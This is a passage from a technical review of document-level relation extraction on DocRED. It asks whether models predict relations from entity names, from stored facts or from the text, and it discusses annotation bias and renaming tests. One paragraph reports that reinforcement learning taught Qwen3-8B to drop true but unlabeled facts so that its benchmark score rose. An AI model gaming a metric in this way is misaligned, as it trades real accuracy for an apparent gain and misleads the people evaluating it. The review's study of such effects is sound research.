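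Models with higher mean average precision did not do better on different data, contrary to what Chen and colleagues expected. Chen and colleagues tested the models on 96 validation documents that other researchers had relabeled from scratch. ATLOP with BERT scored 40.6% F1, ATLOP with RoBERTa 42.1%, DocuNet 42.8%, KD 45.8% and SSAN 48.7%. This reverses their order on mean average precision, apart from a near tie between KD and SSAN. Five models are too few to establish a rule, and the test changed the labels but not the kind of document, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test of their prediction needs data from a different source.

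They also recommend training models on human evidence, and cite EIDER, which had the best score on the relabeled documents (50.0%). But when they masked the evidence words, EIDER kept 85% of its predictions, a larger share than either version of ATLOP kept. Training on evidence sentences may have improved EIDER's answers without making them depend on the words that people use as evidence.

### What a narrow scope would mean

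The claim that models reason in a "strikingly narrow scope" is a criticism only if the task requires a wide one, and for people it usually doesn't. In *Three Sentences Are All You Need*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) counted the sentences that DocRED's annotators had marked as evidence for each fact, in documents that average eight sentences. The annotators marked one sentence for 49.7% of facts, two for 34.3%, three for 8.4%, four or more for 3.8%, and none for 3.7%. These figures may overstate what a reader needs, because the annotators marked every relevant sentence rather than the smallest sufficient set.

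Extraction models can score higher when given only part of a document. Huang and colleagues wrote simple rules to select sentences that connect each pair of entities, such as nearby sentences that mention them or sentences linked by a third entity. The rules kept an average of 2.7 sentences per pair. A recurrent network given only these sentences reached 56.2% F1 on the test set, compared with 51.1% for a similar network given whole documents.

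*Entity and Evidence Guided Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2021) reports a much higher figure, about 87% F1, for models trained and tested only on the annotated evidence sentences, compared with about 63% for the best models on full documents. Some of that gain probably arises because unrelated pairs have no evidence sentences, so the choice of sentences can reveal which entities are related. The rules of Huang and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't use the annotations.

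The number of words a model seems to need also depends on how researchers look for them. When Klöser and colleagues started with the two expressions and added words, RoBERTa often needed nothing more. When they started with the whole sentence and removed the least influential words for as long as the prediction held, hardly any cases ended with only the two expressions. The "A X B" template also starts from the names, an approach that tends to give a lower number.

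Removing sentences from whole documents suggests a different conclusion from the template. Xu and colleagues found that GAIN could lose a correct prediction about a drummer when they deleted a sentence about his band's record deal. They also compared predicted probabilities before and after removing a random sentence that seemed irrelevant. For ordinary models, the two probabilities often differed considerably. They don't report how often the final answer changed, and a small shift is enough to change it when a probability is close to the threshold. Still, a model that used only the names would give the same probability with or without the irrelevant sentence.

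Xu and colleagues also measured how important each sentence was to a prediction by how much the probability of the relation fell when they removed it. For three ordinary models, this measure picked out the sentences that people had marked as evidence with an F1 between 64% and 68%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore the evidence. However, evidence sentences usually mention the entities, and most entities in DocRED are mentioned only once. Removing an evidence sentence therefore often removes the name too, so the probability may fall because the name is missing rather than because the statement is.

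The effect of deleting the record-deal sentence is therefore evidence against the literal claim that models do not read, but it is little evidence that they read well. GAIN's answer depended on context that was irrelevant to the drummer's membership, and most of the predictions in Chen and colleagues' test stayed the same when the relevant words were removed.

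## The view that names are proper evidence and models also use the text

A reader who sees the names "John Stanistreet" and "Bendigo" in a biography can rule out most of DocRED's 96 relations before reading the rest. Bendigo is a town, so it can't be Stanistreet's spouse or date of birth. On a more favorable view of the name-only results, extraction models similarly use the names to narrow down the possible relations and the text to choose among them.

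On this view, names are legitimate evidence, and a high name-only score does not rule out that models also read the text. Whether they do has to be tested, and the most useful experiments so far are on single sentences and on natural language inference, a related task.

### Names, types and text in single sentences

In *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2020) compared how well BERT classified relations from whole sentences, from the names alone and from sentences with the names hidden. On Wiki80, a set of Wikipedia sentences that each express one of 80 relations, BERT classified 86.1% correctly with the whole sentence, 76.3% with only the names and 73.4% with the names hidden. On TACRED, its F1 was 66.6%, 41.2% and 55.4% for the same three inputs. BERT therefore did better with only the names than with only the context on Wiki80, but worse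 on TACRED. Han and colleagues found the Wiki80 result counterintuitive because people classify relations mainly from the text.

In *Learning from Context or Names?* (2020), Peng, Gao and colleagues, largely the same group, added two inputs in which entity types replace the names. The table gives F1 on TACRED for BERT and for a convolutional network, an older design without pretraining.

| Input | Convolutional network | BERT |
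|---|---:|---:|
| Sentence with names | 54.7% | 68.3% |
| Sentence with types instead of names | 59.1% | 68.6% |
| Sentence with neutral symbols (context-only) | 44.1% | 57.0% |
| Names only | 43.4% | 46.6% |
| Types only | 29.5% | 27.7% |

BERT's score fell 11.3 points when the names were hidden and 21.7 when the text was removed, so Peng and colleagues call context the main source of its predictions. They conclude that names mostly supply types, because giving BERT labels such as "person" and "date" in place of the names recovered all 11.3 points.

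But names carry much more information than types. Without the text, BERT scored 46.6% with names and 27.7% with types. The extra 19 points must come from finer categories, stored facts or the frequency of particular names in the training data. This information did not raise BERT's score when the model also had the sentence and the types.

The models tested with type symbols in place of names were almost certainly retrained, since a model that has never seen a type symbol can't interpret it. These tests are therefore only indirect evidence about the model given the full sentence. However, Peng and colleagues report that 95.7% of the correct answers BERT gave with names were also correct with types. This overlap is less impressive if it includes correct answers of "no relation", the label for 79.5% of TACRED.

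Individual errors show that names can both mislead a model and help it. One sentence says that a woman "was born in Washington state", but BERT answered that she lived there. In the training data, "Washington" had appeared only with the relation for a person's state of residence. When given types instead of names, BERT failed to recognize that "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw" were the same boy. The names make this obvious, and they are proper evidence that the types don't provide.

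Peng and colleagues also sampled a tenth of the sentences that BERT got wrong with the names hidden but right with them visible. After they discarded mislabeled sentences, 42% of the rest had a clear pattern that the model had missed. One such sentence introduced Jacinto Suarez as a "Nicaraguan deputy to the Central American Parliament". In another 31%, even a person could not tell the relation without the names. The leader of "the Baptist group" is presumably a Baptist, but nobody can infer this once a symbol has replaced "Baptist". In the remaining 27%, hiding the names made the sentence ambiguous, for example between a country and a state.

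In 58% of these cases, the names were evidence that any reader would need. Peng and colleagues suspect that in the other 42% the model with visible names relies on them because it can't interpret the pattern. The names may also help it interpret the pattern. BERT may recognise "deputy to" more reliably when the names show that a person comes before it and a parliament after it. BERT performs equally well with types, which favors this explanation because the word "person" carries no stored facts about Suarez.

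Models do best with both names and types. Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, trained a large version of BERT on TACRED and obtained 69.7% F1 with names, 70.6% with types instead of names, and 72.9% with both. Adding types to the names improved F1 by three to four points on TACRED, but by less than one point on a relabeled version of the dataset. Zhou and Chen suggest that the wrong labels in TACRED are biased toward what the names and types imply. If so, part of the gain on the original dataset came from models making the same wrong guesses as the annotators.

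### Why the name-only share differs between datasets

Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison on other datasets. The table below gives BERT's scores, measured as accuracy for Wiki80 and FewRel and as F1 for the rest. In FewRel, the model gets one example sentence for each of five relations and must choose which of the five a new sentence expresses.

| Dataset | Material | Unrelated pairs | Full input | Names only | Share |
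|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wiki80 | Wikipedia | none | 91.3% | 78.1% | 86% |
| SemEval | general text | 17.4% | 87.1% | 67.7% | 78% |
| FewRel 1.0 | Wikipedia | none | 91.1% | 70.1% | 77% |
| TACRED | news and web | 79.5% | 68.3% | 46.6% | 68% |
| ChemProt | biomedicine | none | 79.2% | 46.3% | 58% |
| FewRel 2.0 | biomedicine | none | 74.6% | 31.6% | 42% |

One reason the shares are high on Wiki80 is that it has no unrelated pairs, so the model only has to decide which relation a sentence expresses. In TACRED, it must usually recognise that there is no relation. Han and colleagues found an even wider gap, with shares of 89% on Wiki80 and 62% on TACRED.

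Wikipedia text also makes it easier to predict relations from names. Many of the entities appeared in BERT's pretraining data, and the relations connect different types of entities, so the types help distinguish them. In ChemProt, every relation connects a chemical with a protein, so the types don't help, and BERT has probably stored few facts about the entities. With the names hidden, BERT reached 77.7% F1 on ChemProt, only 1.5 points below its score on the full sentence.

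The table understates the difference, because some correct answers require no information. A random guess on FewRel is right 20% of the time. Counting only accuracy above 20%, names alone achieve 70% of the full performance on FewRel 1.0 and 21% on FewRel 2.0. When Peng and colleagues trained BERT on just 49 ChemProt sentences, it scored 36.2% with every kind of input, presumably by always giving the most common answer. Counting only accuracy above 36.2%, names alone achieve about 23% of the full performance on ChemProt.

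SemEval's sentences connect ordinary nouns, not named people or places, so a model can't have memorized biographical facts about them. The words "coffee" and "cup" suggest a content and its container to anyone who knows English. A share of 78% on such pairs shows how much a model can predict from general knowledge of word meanings, and it would be odd to call using that knowledge cheating.

The 85% share on DocRED is close to the share on Wiki80, which has no unrelated pairs, and far above the share on TACRED. This adds weak support to the suspicion that the DocRED test left out unrelated pairs. The support is weak because DocRED, like Wiki80, comes from Wikipedia, and because Chen and colleagues probably did not retrain their models on names.

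### Information that is sufficient and information that is used

Researchers on natural language inference had already argued about what such results mean. In that task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67% of SNLI, the best-known dataset, and about 53% of its successor MultiNLI, where always giving the most common answer would be right about 35% of the time. The crowd-workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that gave the classifier clues. To contradict a picture caption, for example, they often wrote that somebody was sleeping or replaced a dog with a cat.

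Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) obtained similar results in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, where models given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common answer on six of ten datasets. They distinguished between a model's use of knowledge about the world, which may be a justifiable part of understanding language, and its use of statistical accidents in a dataset, which is not. A model that treats the word "cat" as a sign of contradiction is using an accident. In relation extraction, a model that sees a person's name and infers that "place of birth" is a possible relation is using knowledge about the world, but one that links "Washington" to residence is using an accident of TACRED.

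Gururangan and colleagues also claimed that ordinary models, which receive both sentences, "rely heavily" on these accidents. Their best model was right on 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved, and on 72.7% of the others. The gap is large, but 72.7% is more than twice the rate of random guessing. The clues in the hypothesis had failed on those examples, so the premise must have contributed a good deal. Some of the gap may exist because those examples are harder for any reader.

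A direct test is to change the part of the input that the model supposedly ignores. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They selected examples that had been solved by a weak model that either saw no context or ignored word order, then rewrote the context by hand so that the right answer changed. For example, for the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the context from a green field to the Sahara. A RoBERTa model trained in the ordinary way was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples, compared with 91% on the original test set. On 300 edited examples from a related dataset, it scored about 75%, compared with 82%.

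A model that ignored the context would have kept its old answers and failed. But accuracy was only 42% when an edit changed the right answer from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that models might ignore the context but not that they do.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, tested the same idea on ten datasets without rewriting anything by hand. For language inference, they replaced each premise with one from a random other example. This nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer, so they counted how often a model gave up its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. On RTE, a small inference dataset, models did so at least 97% of the time. On MultiNLI the rate ranged from 47% to 82% across models, so at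 the low end a model kept about half of these answers even with an unrelated premise.

A strong partial-input baseline did not predict this failure. Partial-input baselines also do well on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, but models trained on the full input changed their answers about 98% of the time. Accuracy does not predict the failure either. When Elazar and colleagues retrained one model with randomly paired MultiNLI sentences added as neutral examples, its rate of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Two extraction models with equal F1 could likewise differ greatly in how much they depend on the document.

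By this standard, the DocRED models look worse than those trained on MultiNLI, since the DocRED models dropped only 11% to 20% of their predictions when Chen and colleagues masked the evidence. The comparison is unequal because masking leaves the rest of the document in place. A closer equivalent would be to put the two names into a document about something else and check whether the model stops predicting the relation.

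A low score on partial input doesn't show that models read the text, either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI in which each premise is the name of the correct label. Each hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, so a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance. A model given both the premise and the hypothesis can score perfectly without understanding a sentence. They also found a milder case in the real SNLI, where adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised BERT's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although that noun seems useless to a person. The low name-only share on ChemProt therefore rules out one shortcut but not others.

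### Extraction models when the names mislead

The evidence that relation extraction models rely on names is sometimes weaker than it sounds. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (2025) describes a "critical overreliance" and notes that over half of TACRED instances can be predicted correctly from the names. But nearly 80% of the instances have no relation, so a program that always answers "no relation" would be correct more often.

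Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, offer better evidence. They took Zhou and Chen's model, trained on whole sentences, and masked everything except the names. For three common relations (a person's job title, employer and origin), the model gave the same answer from the names alone as from the full sentence more than half the time. In over 80% of cases, the full-sentence answer was among its top two answers from the names. These results don't show what the model does when names and text disagree.

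Another of their experiments bears on that question. Wang and colleagues kept only the test sentences for which the names suggested a wrong answer. If they used each model's own name-only answers to select the sentences, a model that always followed the names would score zero. Zhou and Chen's model scored 56.4%, compared with 63.1% on the whole test set. LUKE, a language model with extra pretraining on entities, scored 51.9%, compared with 58.8%. (These figures are averages of the F1 for each relation, so they are lower than the TACRED scores above.)

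This is the best support for the view that models use both names and text, at least in single sentences. But some of the "misleading" answers may have been reactions to the unfamiliar masks rather than to the names, and such cases would be easy to get right with the full sentence.

Wang and colleagues also proposed to correct predictions by subtracting the scores that a model gives to the names alone and to an empty input:

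corrected score = score(sentence) − λ₁ × score(names only) − λ₂ × score(empty input)

They chose the two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, on separate validation data. The correction raised Zhou and Chen's model from 56.4% to 73.6% on the selected sentences, but only from 63.1% to 64.4% on the whole test set. The name-only answer is always wrong in the selected sentences, so lowering its score is bound to help there. The small gain on the whole test set is a better estimate of how much the names reduce performance on TACRED.

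### Narrowing the options or settling the answer

The main objection to this view is that entity types, though legitimate evidence, should only limit which relations are possible, and that only the text can show whether one of them holds. Wang and colleagues examined a sentence reporting that a farm worker named Bibi refused her colleagues' demands that she convert to Islam. Zhou and Chen's model answered that Islam was her religion, and gave the same answer when it was given only the two names. Religion is the only relation the types allow here, and the model treated it as if the sentence had stated it.

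Rosenman and colleagues measured how common this error is, using the only relation in TACRED that can connect a person with a religion. They collected 21,284 Wikipedia sentences containing both and ran a RoBERTa model on them. It predicted the relation in 8,156, or 38%, and in a sample of 100 of these predictions, 42 were wrong. A model that used only the entity types would have predicted the relation every time, so this one did use the sentences, but it predicted the relation on too little evidence from them.

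Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much to demand. If r means that the text states the relation, then

odds(r | names, text) = odds(r | names) × P(text | r, names) / P(text | not r, names)

The names set the starting odds, and the text should raise or lower them. If 58% of the 8,156 predictions were right, at least 22% of all the sentences stated the person's religion, which gives starting odds of about 0.28. At those odds, the model should predict the relation only if the sentence is more than 3.5 times as likely when the relation is stated as when it isn't. A sentence about refusing to convert should lower the odds to nearly zero. In datasets without unrelated pairs, "not stated" is never the right answer, so a model can score well without learning to lower the odds that far.

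A model can use the text and still extract a wrong relation. Rosenman and colleagues describe a shortcut in which a model checks that the entity types fit and that the sentence mentions the relation, but not that the relation holds between these two entities. Given "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", such a model also predicts that John was born in 1561. It would do badly on names alone and on text alone, so those two tests would not distinguish it from a model that combines both sources properly.

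On their challenge sentences, which often contain several suitable pairs, the RoBERTa model correctly classified 82.9% of the pairs that had the relation and 65.3% of those that did not. They blame the errors on TACRED, which usually has one labeled pair per sentence and so does little to teach a model which entities a statement concerns. DocRED should reduce this problem because its models must classify every pair in the document.

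How serious these errors are depends on what the system is for. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) defend using default assumptions to understand language. For example, a system asked in 2022 who the US president was should have answered Joe Biden, unless the context was the first season of *The West Wing*. Removing every such association from the training data would also remove useful knowledge. But they also propose that models abstain or ask for clarification when the context is insufficient. In relation extraction, a model can already abstain by answering NA.

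Recent work on multiple-choice tests similarly defends partial-input success. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that language models can answer many questions from the choices alone, sometimes by inferring the missing question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, therefore flags an item only if models solve it without the question and also fail to reconstruct the question. This is reasonable for a test of knowledge, because a model that reconstructs the question and answers it has shown the skill being tested. In relation extraction, however, the task is to report what the document states, and a model that sees only "Obama" and "the US" has to guess at that, though it may guess correctly.

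## The view that the benchmark rewards recall of known facts

Both views discussed so far rest on the assumption that DocRED's labels fairly record what the documents state. Another explanation of the name-only score is that the labels may have come from a knowledge base, which is a database of facts about entities. A model that knows the same facts could then score well without reading the documents, and its score would mostly reflect how people built the dataset rather than how the model works.

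DocRED's labels came largely from Wikidata, but people checked them against the documents. So the strength of this view depends on how good those checks were and which facts they missed.

### Recommend-revise labeling

With about 360 ordered pairs per document and 96 relations, an annotator starting from nothing would face nearly 35,000 yes-or-no questions per document. Yao and colleagues considered this infeasible. They used a procedure that Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, call "recommend-revise":

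1. Annotators corrected the list of names that a program had found in the document and grouped the names that refer to the same entity.
2. A program matched each name to possible Wikidata entries, using Wikidata's lists of names and aliases, the hyperlinks in the article and an entity-linking tool.
3. The program recommended every relation that Wikidata records between those entries, an average of 19.9 per document. Extraction models recommended another 7.8.
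4. Annotators removed the recommendations that the document did not support, added relations that were missing and marked the evidence sentences. More experienced annotators then reviewed the result.

The annotators kept 57.2% of the recommendations from Wikidata and 48.2% of those from the models. Wikidata supplied about 11.4 accepted facts per document, and the finished dataset has about 12.5 per document. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures that at least 90% of the accepted recommendations came from Wikidata.

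The same figures can be used to estimate what pure recall could achieve. A program that output every Wikidata recommendation without checking the text would make 19.9 predictions per document and get 11.4 right. Its precision would be 57%, its recall 91% and its F1 about 70%, compared with around 65% for the best models of 2023. The comparison favors the program because annotators started from its output and may have accepted doubtful facts. Also, no language model stores all of Wikidata. Still, if a lookup can reach 70%, a score of 63% does not establish that a model reads the documents.

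### The facts that annotators missed

To find out what this procedure had missed, Huang and colleagues had two experts relabel 96 validation documents. Each expert checked every pair of entities using only the text, without recommendations, which took about half an hour per document. Their agreement was fairly good (0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they settled their differences by discussion. Huang and colleagues then added any DocRED labels that the experts had not marked, assuming the original labels were correct.

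| Labels for the same 96 documents | Facts | Share with popular relations | Popularity of the less popular entity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recommended and kept | 1,167 | 56.5% | 85.2 |
| DocRED after revision | 1,214 | 55.7% | 84.4 |
| Relabeled from scratch | 3,308 | 48.8% | 67.4 |
| Missing from DocRED | 2,094 | 44.8% | 57.5 |

A relation counts as popular if it is on Wikidata's list of the 100 most used properties, which includes 25 of DocRED's 96 relations. An entity's popularity is the number of times it appears in Wikidata's facts. The last column gives the popularity of the less popular entity in each pair, averaged over all the facts in the row.

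DocRED's annotators added only 47 facts to the recommendations and left out 2,094, nearly two thirds of the total. The missing facts tend to involve less popular relations and entities.

Huang and colleagues blame the design of the task. An annotator can check a recommendation by looking for evidence about one pair of entities, but has to go through all the pairs to find a missing fact, which is the work the recommendations were meant to save. In 45% of the few facts annotators added, both entities occur in the same sentence, compared with about 20% of all missing facts, which suggests that annotators picked whatever was easiest to spot.

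The article on the actor Michael Imperioli, for example, says in similar words each time that he appeared in *The Sopranos*, *Law & Order*, *Detroit 1-8-7* and *Mad Dogs*, but DocRED labels him as a cast member of only the first two. Those two have about 200 links each in Wikidata and the others fewer than 50, so the program recommended only the famous series. A model can therefore get a point by remembering the cast of *The Sopranos* without reading the article, while one that reads about his role in *Mad Dogs* and reports it loses precision.

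### How the missing facts affect models

Huang and colleagues trained five models on DocRED's labels and scored them on the 96 documents against both the original labels and the new ones. ATLOP's F1 fell from 62.5% on the original labels to 44.5% on the new ones. Its precision rose from 66.3% to 90.3%, while its recall fell from 59.1% to 29.5%. The other four models followed the same pattern.

These percentages imply that ATLOP made about 1,080 predictions. About 720 match DocRED's labels, and the original scoring counts the other 360 as errors. The new labels confirm about 260 of those 360, so most of ATLOP's apparent errors were true facts that DocRED's annotators had left out.

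This counts against the strongest form of the recall view. Those 260 facts are not among the recommendations annotators accepted, so knowing Wikidata would not have been enough to find most of them. ATLOP could still have guessed some from entity types or recalled them from Wikipedia articles.

ATLOP's precision is also hard to explain if it only recalls known facts. Annotators rejected 43% of Wikidata's recommendations, but only about 10% of ATLOP's predictions lack support in the new labels. Part of this difference comes from recommendations in which the program had matched a name to the wrong entity, an error that ATLOP would not be expected to repeat.

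A better test would count how often models predict the Wikidata facts that annotators rejected because the document did not state them. A model that recites known facts would predict many more of these than a model that reads the document. Huang and colleagues obtained the original recommendations from DocRED's creators but used those that annotators had rejected only as training examples.

Like the dataset, the models are also biased toward popular facts. ATLOP's recall was 12.9 points higher for popular relations than for others, and recall rose with entity popularity for all five models. The gap between relations was 12.5 points for a recurrent network that does not start from a pretrained language model. That network has few stored facts to draw on, so its bias probably comes from DocRED's training labels.

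Training could cause this. Models normally learn from every unlabeled pair as an example of "no relation", so training penalizes a model for reporting that Imperioli was in *Mad Dogs*. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by training GAIN with only the rejected recommendations as examples of "no relation". GAIN then found more facts with less popular relations, and its recall depended less on the popularity of the entities. This supports their explanation, though a model that sees so few negative examples may simply predict more relations overall.

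### Why names give away the popular facts

Entities with many facts in Wikidata tend to be the ones people write about most. A language model usually sees *The Sopranos* far more often during pretraining than *Detroit 1-8-7*, so it is more likely to learn the first show's cast. Popular relations, such as country and publication date, are also easy to guess from the types of the entities. DocRED therefore records a larger share of the facts that a model can predict from names than of the facts that require reading.

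The figures of Huang and colleagues limit how much the preference for popular relations can raise name-only recall. If names gave away every fact with a popular relation and no others, a name-only model would find 55.7% of the facts that DocRED records in the 96 documents and 48.8% of the facts in the new labels. In this extreme case, the preference raises recall by about 7 points. The real effect must be smaller, as long as recorded and missing facts with equally popular relations are equally easy to guess.

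Entity popularity may have a larger effect. The less popular entity in each fact has an average popularity of 84.4 for recorded facts and 57.5 for missing ones, but we can't infer from these averages how many of the facts a model could guess. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by reporting their name-only score separately for popular and obscure entities. If the score were just as high for obscure entities, stored facts could not be the main explanation.

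### Labels that the documents do not support

Missing labels penalize careful reading, but a label that the document does not support rewards recall directly, because a model can match it only by knowing or guessing the fact. The rules forbade such labels, but annotators can add them by mistake when they recognize the names, such as "Obama" and "the US".

While marking evidence words, Chen and colleagues' annotators found four facts with the wrong relation, 44 that nobody could infer from the document, and 90 with the wrong evidence sentences. At least eleven of the 44 are "country" labels, which people would most easily supply from a familiar name, and five of those eleven come from the article on Mehmet Çetingöz.

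However, 44 facts are only about 0.6% of the 7,342 that Chen and colleagues annotated. They may have missed some unsupported labels, because their annotators also recognized famous names, though having to mark the supporting words makes such labels harder to overlook. *Re2-DocRED* (Heng, Tong and Wong, 2026) describes false labels in DocRED as a significant problem. But even ten times as many would account for only a small part of a 53% score, and the main bias is in which true facts DocRED records.

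### Re-DocRED and later corrections

In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to fill in the missing labels in a revised dataset, Re-DocRED. They used the models ATLOP, DocuNet and KD to find candidate relations in the 4,053 training and validation documents, which annotators then checked. They also used logical rules, for example to add the reverse of a recorded relation. The average number of facts per validation document rose from 12.3 to 34.7, close to the 34.5 that Huang and colleagues found by relabeling from scratch. Tan and colleagues kept all the original labels, so any unsupported ones remain.

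Training on the added labels greatly increases the share of facts a model finds. Li, Jia and Zheng (2023), in *Semi-automatic Data Enhancement for Document-Level Relation Extraction with Distant Supervision*, tested DREEAM, a model that also learns from evidence sentences. With RoBERTa as its base, DREEAM found 36% of the facts in Re-DocRED's test set when trained on DocRED and 72% when trained on Re-DocRED.

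It is uncertain whether the new labels reduce the advantage of names, because Tan and colleagues did not run a name-only test and Chen and colleagues left Re-DocRED to future work. More facts about obscure entities should make stored knowledge less useful. But the candidate facts came from the same kind of models that Chen and colleagues say rely on names. If those models do rely on names, many of the added facts will be predictable from names, even though the documents support them.

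Many of the additions are also geographic. Sun counted 22,754 additions in 998 validation documents, and 29% of them have the relation "located in the administrative territorial entity", which links, for example, a town to its state. Anyone who recognizes the names "Bendigo" and "Victoria" can supply this relation without reading a document. More complete labels could therefore leave the name-only score almost unchanged, or even raise it.

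Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the choice of candidates matters. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, propose relations in its own words for the 500 test documents. A second model mapped these proposals to DocRED's list of relations, and people checked the results against the text. This added 2,078 facts, many with rare relations. The version of DREEAM that had found 72% of Re-DocRED's facts found only 2% of the added ones.

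This drop comes partly from how the comparison was set up. Models similar to DREEAM had proposed candidate facts for Re-DocRED, so the facts left over were mostly ones that such models do not predict. DREEAM found 12% to 22% of these after training on labels generated with GPT-3.5. Its high score on Re-DocRED therefore depends partly on predicting the same kinds of facts as the models that helped label that dataset.

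Heng and colleagues found that even these corrected datasets were far from complete. They applied more rules for reverse and related facts, and five annotators checked further candidates that language models had proposed for the test documents. This increased the number of test facts by another half, from 19,526 to 29,268. AutoRE, a model trained on Re-DocRED that must also find the entities itself, had a recall of 48% on Re-DocRED's test set and 30% on the expanded one.

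Language models are useful for annotation here only because people check their proposals. *DOREMI* (2026), which deals with rare relations in DocRED, rejects language models as annotators because their labels could add even more noise than automatic labeling from Wikidata. In the paper's tests, GPT reached about 8% F1 on DocRED.

These corrections make the labels more complete but don't remove facts that a model may already have learned. *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals* (2024) addresses that problem by replacing the entities in Re-DocRED's documents.

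### What biased labels leave unexplained

If the benchmark mainly rewarded stored facts, a model that has stored more of them should score higher. GPT-5.2 has almost certainly stored far more than RoBERTa, yet Sun measured GPT-5.2's F1 at only 29.8% with a basic prompt. Missing labels do not explain the low score, because the same predictions scored 28.6% against Re-DocRED. GPT-5.2 had to list relations instead of classifying every entity pair, so it may have omitted many facts. It also was not trained on DocRED's labels, whereas a model like ATLOP learns from thousands of documents which kinds of facts the annotators tended to record.

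Another of Sun's experiments shows this kind of learning. He used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to train the smaller language model Qwen3-8B on DocRED. Its F1 rose by 2.5 points on DocRED's labels, but the gain disappeared when he scored the same predictions against Re-DocRED. About 20% of the predictions that the model had learned to drop were true facts stated in the documents but missing from DocRED's labels, so its score had improved partly because it stopped reporting them.

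The recall view is more convincing if it covers learned labeling habits as well as stored facts. It then explains why models can predict many relations in DocRED from entity names alone, and why a higher score does not necessarily mean better reading.

This view does not explain why models kept 79% to 89% of their predictions after Chen and colleagues masked the evidence. Biased test labels can give a model credit for a guess, but they cannot make a trained model ignore a change in its input. The view can explain the result only if training on biased labels also taught the models to predict familiar facts whether or not the text states them. This is plausible, since little in DocRED would train them to do otherwise. But the fault would then be in the models too, and correcting the test labels would not remove it.

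## What models do when the names change and the text stays

Suppose someone replaces "John Stanistreet" with "Peter Hallam" and "Bendigo" with "Maryborough" throughout Stanistreet's biography. In the edited text, Hallam was born in Maryborough. A model that reads the document should extract this fact as readily as the original, but a model that had recalled Stanistreet's birthplace from training, or had learned which relations usually go with Bendigo, no longer has a basis for its answer.

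Unlike the name-only test, a renaming test gives the model a complete document. But it is informative only if the new text still states the same relations. If "Bendigo" became "1971", the text would give Stanistreet's year of birth instead of a birthplace, and a model would be right to stop predicting a place of birth.

### Masked, shuffled and unseen names

Chen and colleagues tried three changes to entity names on the six models from their evidence tests. They masked every name, shuffled the names among the entities of each document, or replaced them with names that never occur in the training data. The table shows F1 on the validation documents.

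| Model | Original names | Masked | Shuffled | Unseen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ATLOP (BERT) | 61.1% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 6.1% |
| ATLOP (RoBERTa) | 63.2% | 27.3% | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| DocuNet | 63.9% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| SSAN | 62.1% | 35.4% | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| EIDER | 64.3% | 35.5% | 23.0% | 8.5% |
| KD | 67.1% | 29.7% | 20.4% | 7.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models predict from entity names, and that a lower score means a model has learned more spurious correlations. The second claim is doubtful. The two versions of ATLOP were trained on the same documents and differ by only two points on the original names, but with masked names the RoBERTa version scores four times as high as the BERT version. The two versions probably react differently to text full of masks, which was not part of either version's training on DocRED. When Peng and colleagues retrained BERT on TACRED sentences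 with hidden names, it lost far less of its F1.

Shuffling can put a date where a person belongs, producing a sentence like "1971 was born in John Stanistreet". Extracting nothing from this sentence is reasonable, but the test counts it as an error. In *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024) object that such attacks change entity types, so some of the labels no longer hold, and that the unseen names came from a very limited source.

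In *Rethinking Document-Level Relation Extraction*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) corrupted the annotations that tell a model where the document mentions each entity, but left the names and the text unchanged. For entities with more than one mention, they dropped half of the mentions, moved the boundaries of half (so that "Spanish Civil War" became "Civil War"), or assigned half to the wrong entity. On DocRED, a BERT model that marks mentions much as ATLOP does fell from 59.8% F1 to 47.3% with dropped mentions, 41.5% with moved boundaries, 25.9% with wrong assignments, and 18.3% with a mixture of all three. Across three models and three datasets, the relative losses ranged from 7.9% to 85.5%. These results matter for practical systems, which have to find the entities themselves. They show that F1 can fall by more than half when the text stays the same, but they are little evidence about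 how models use names.

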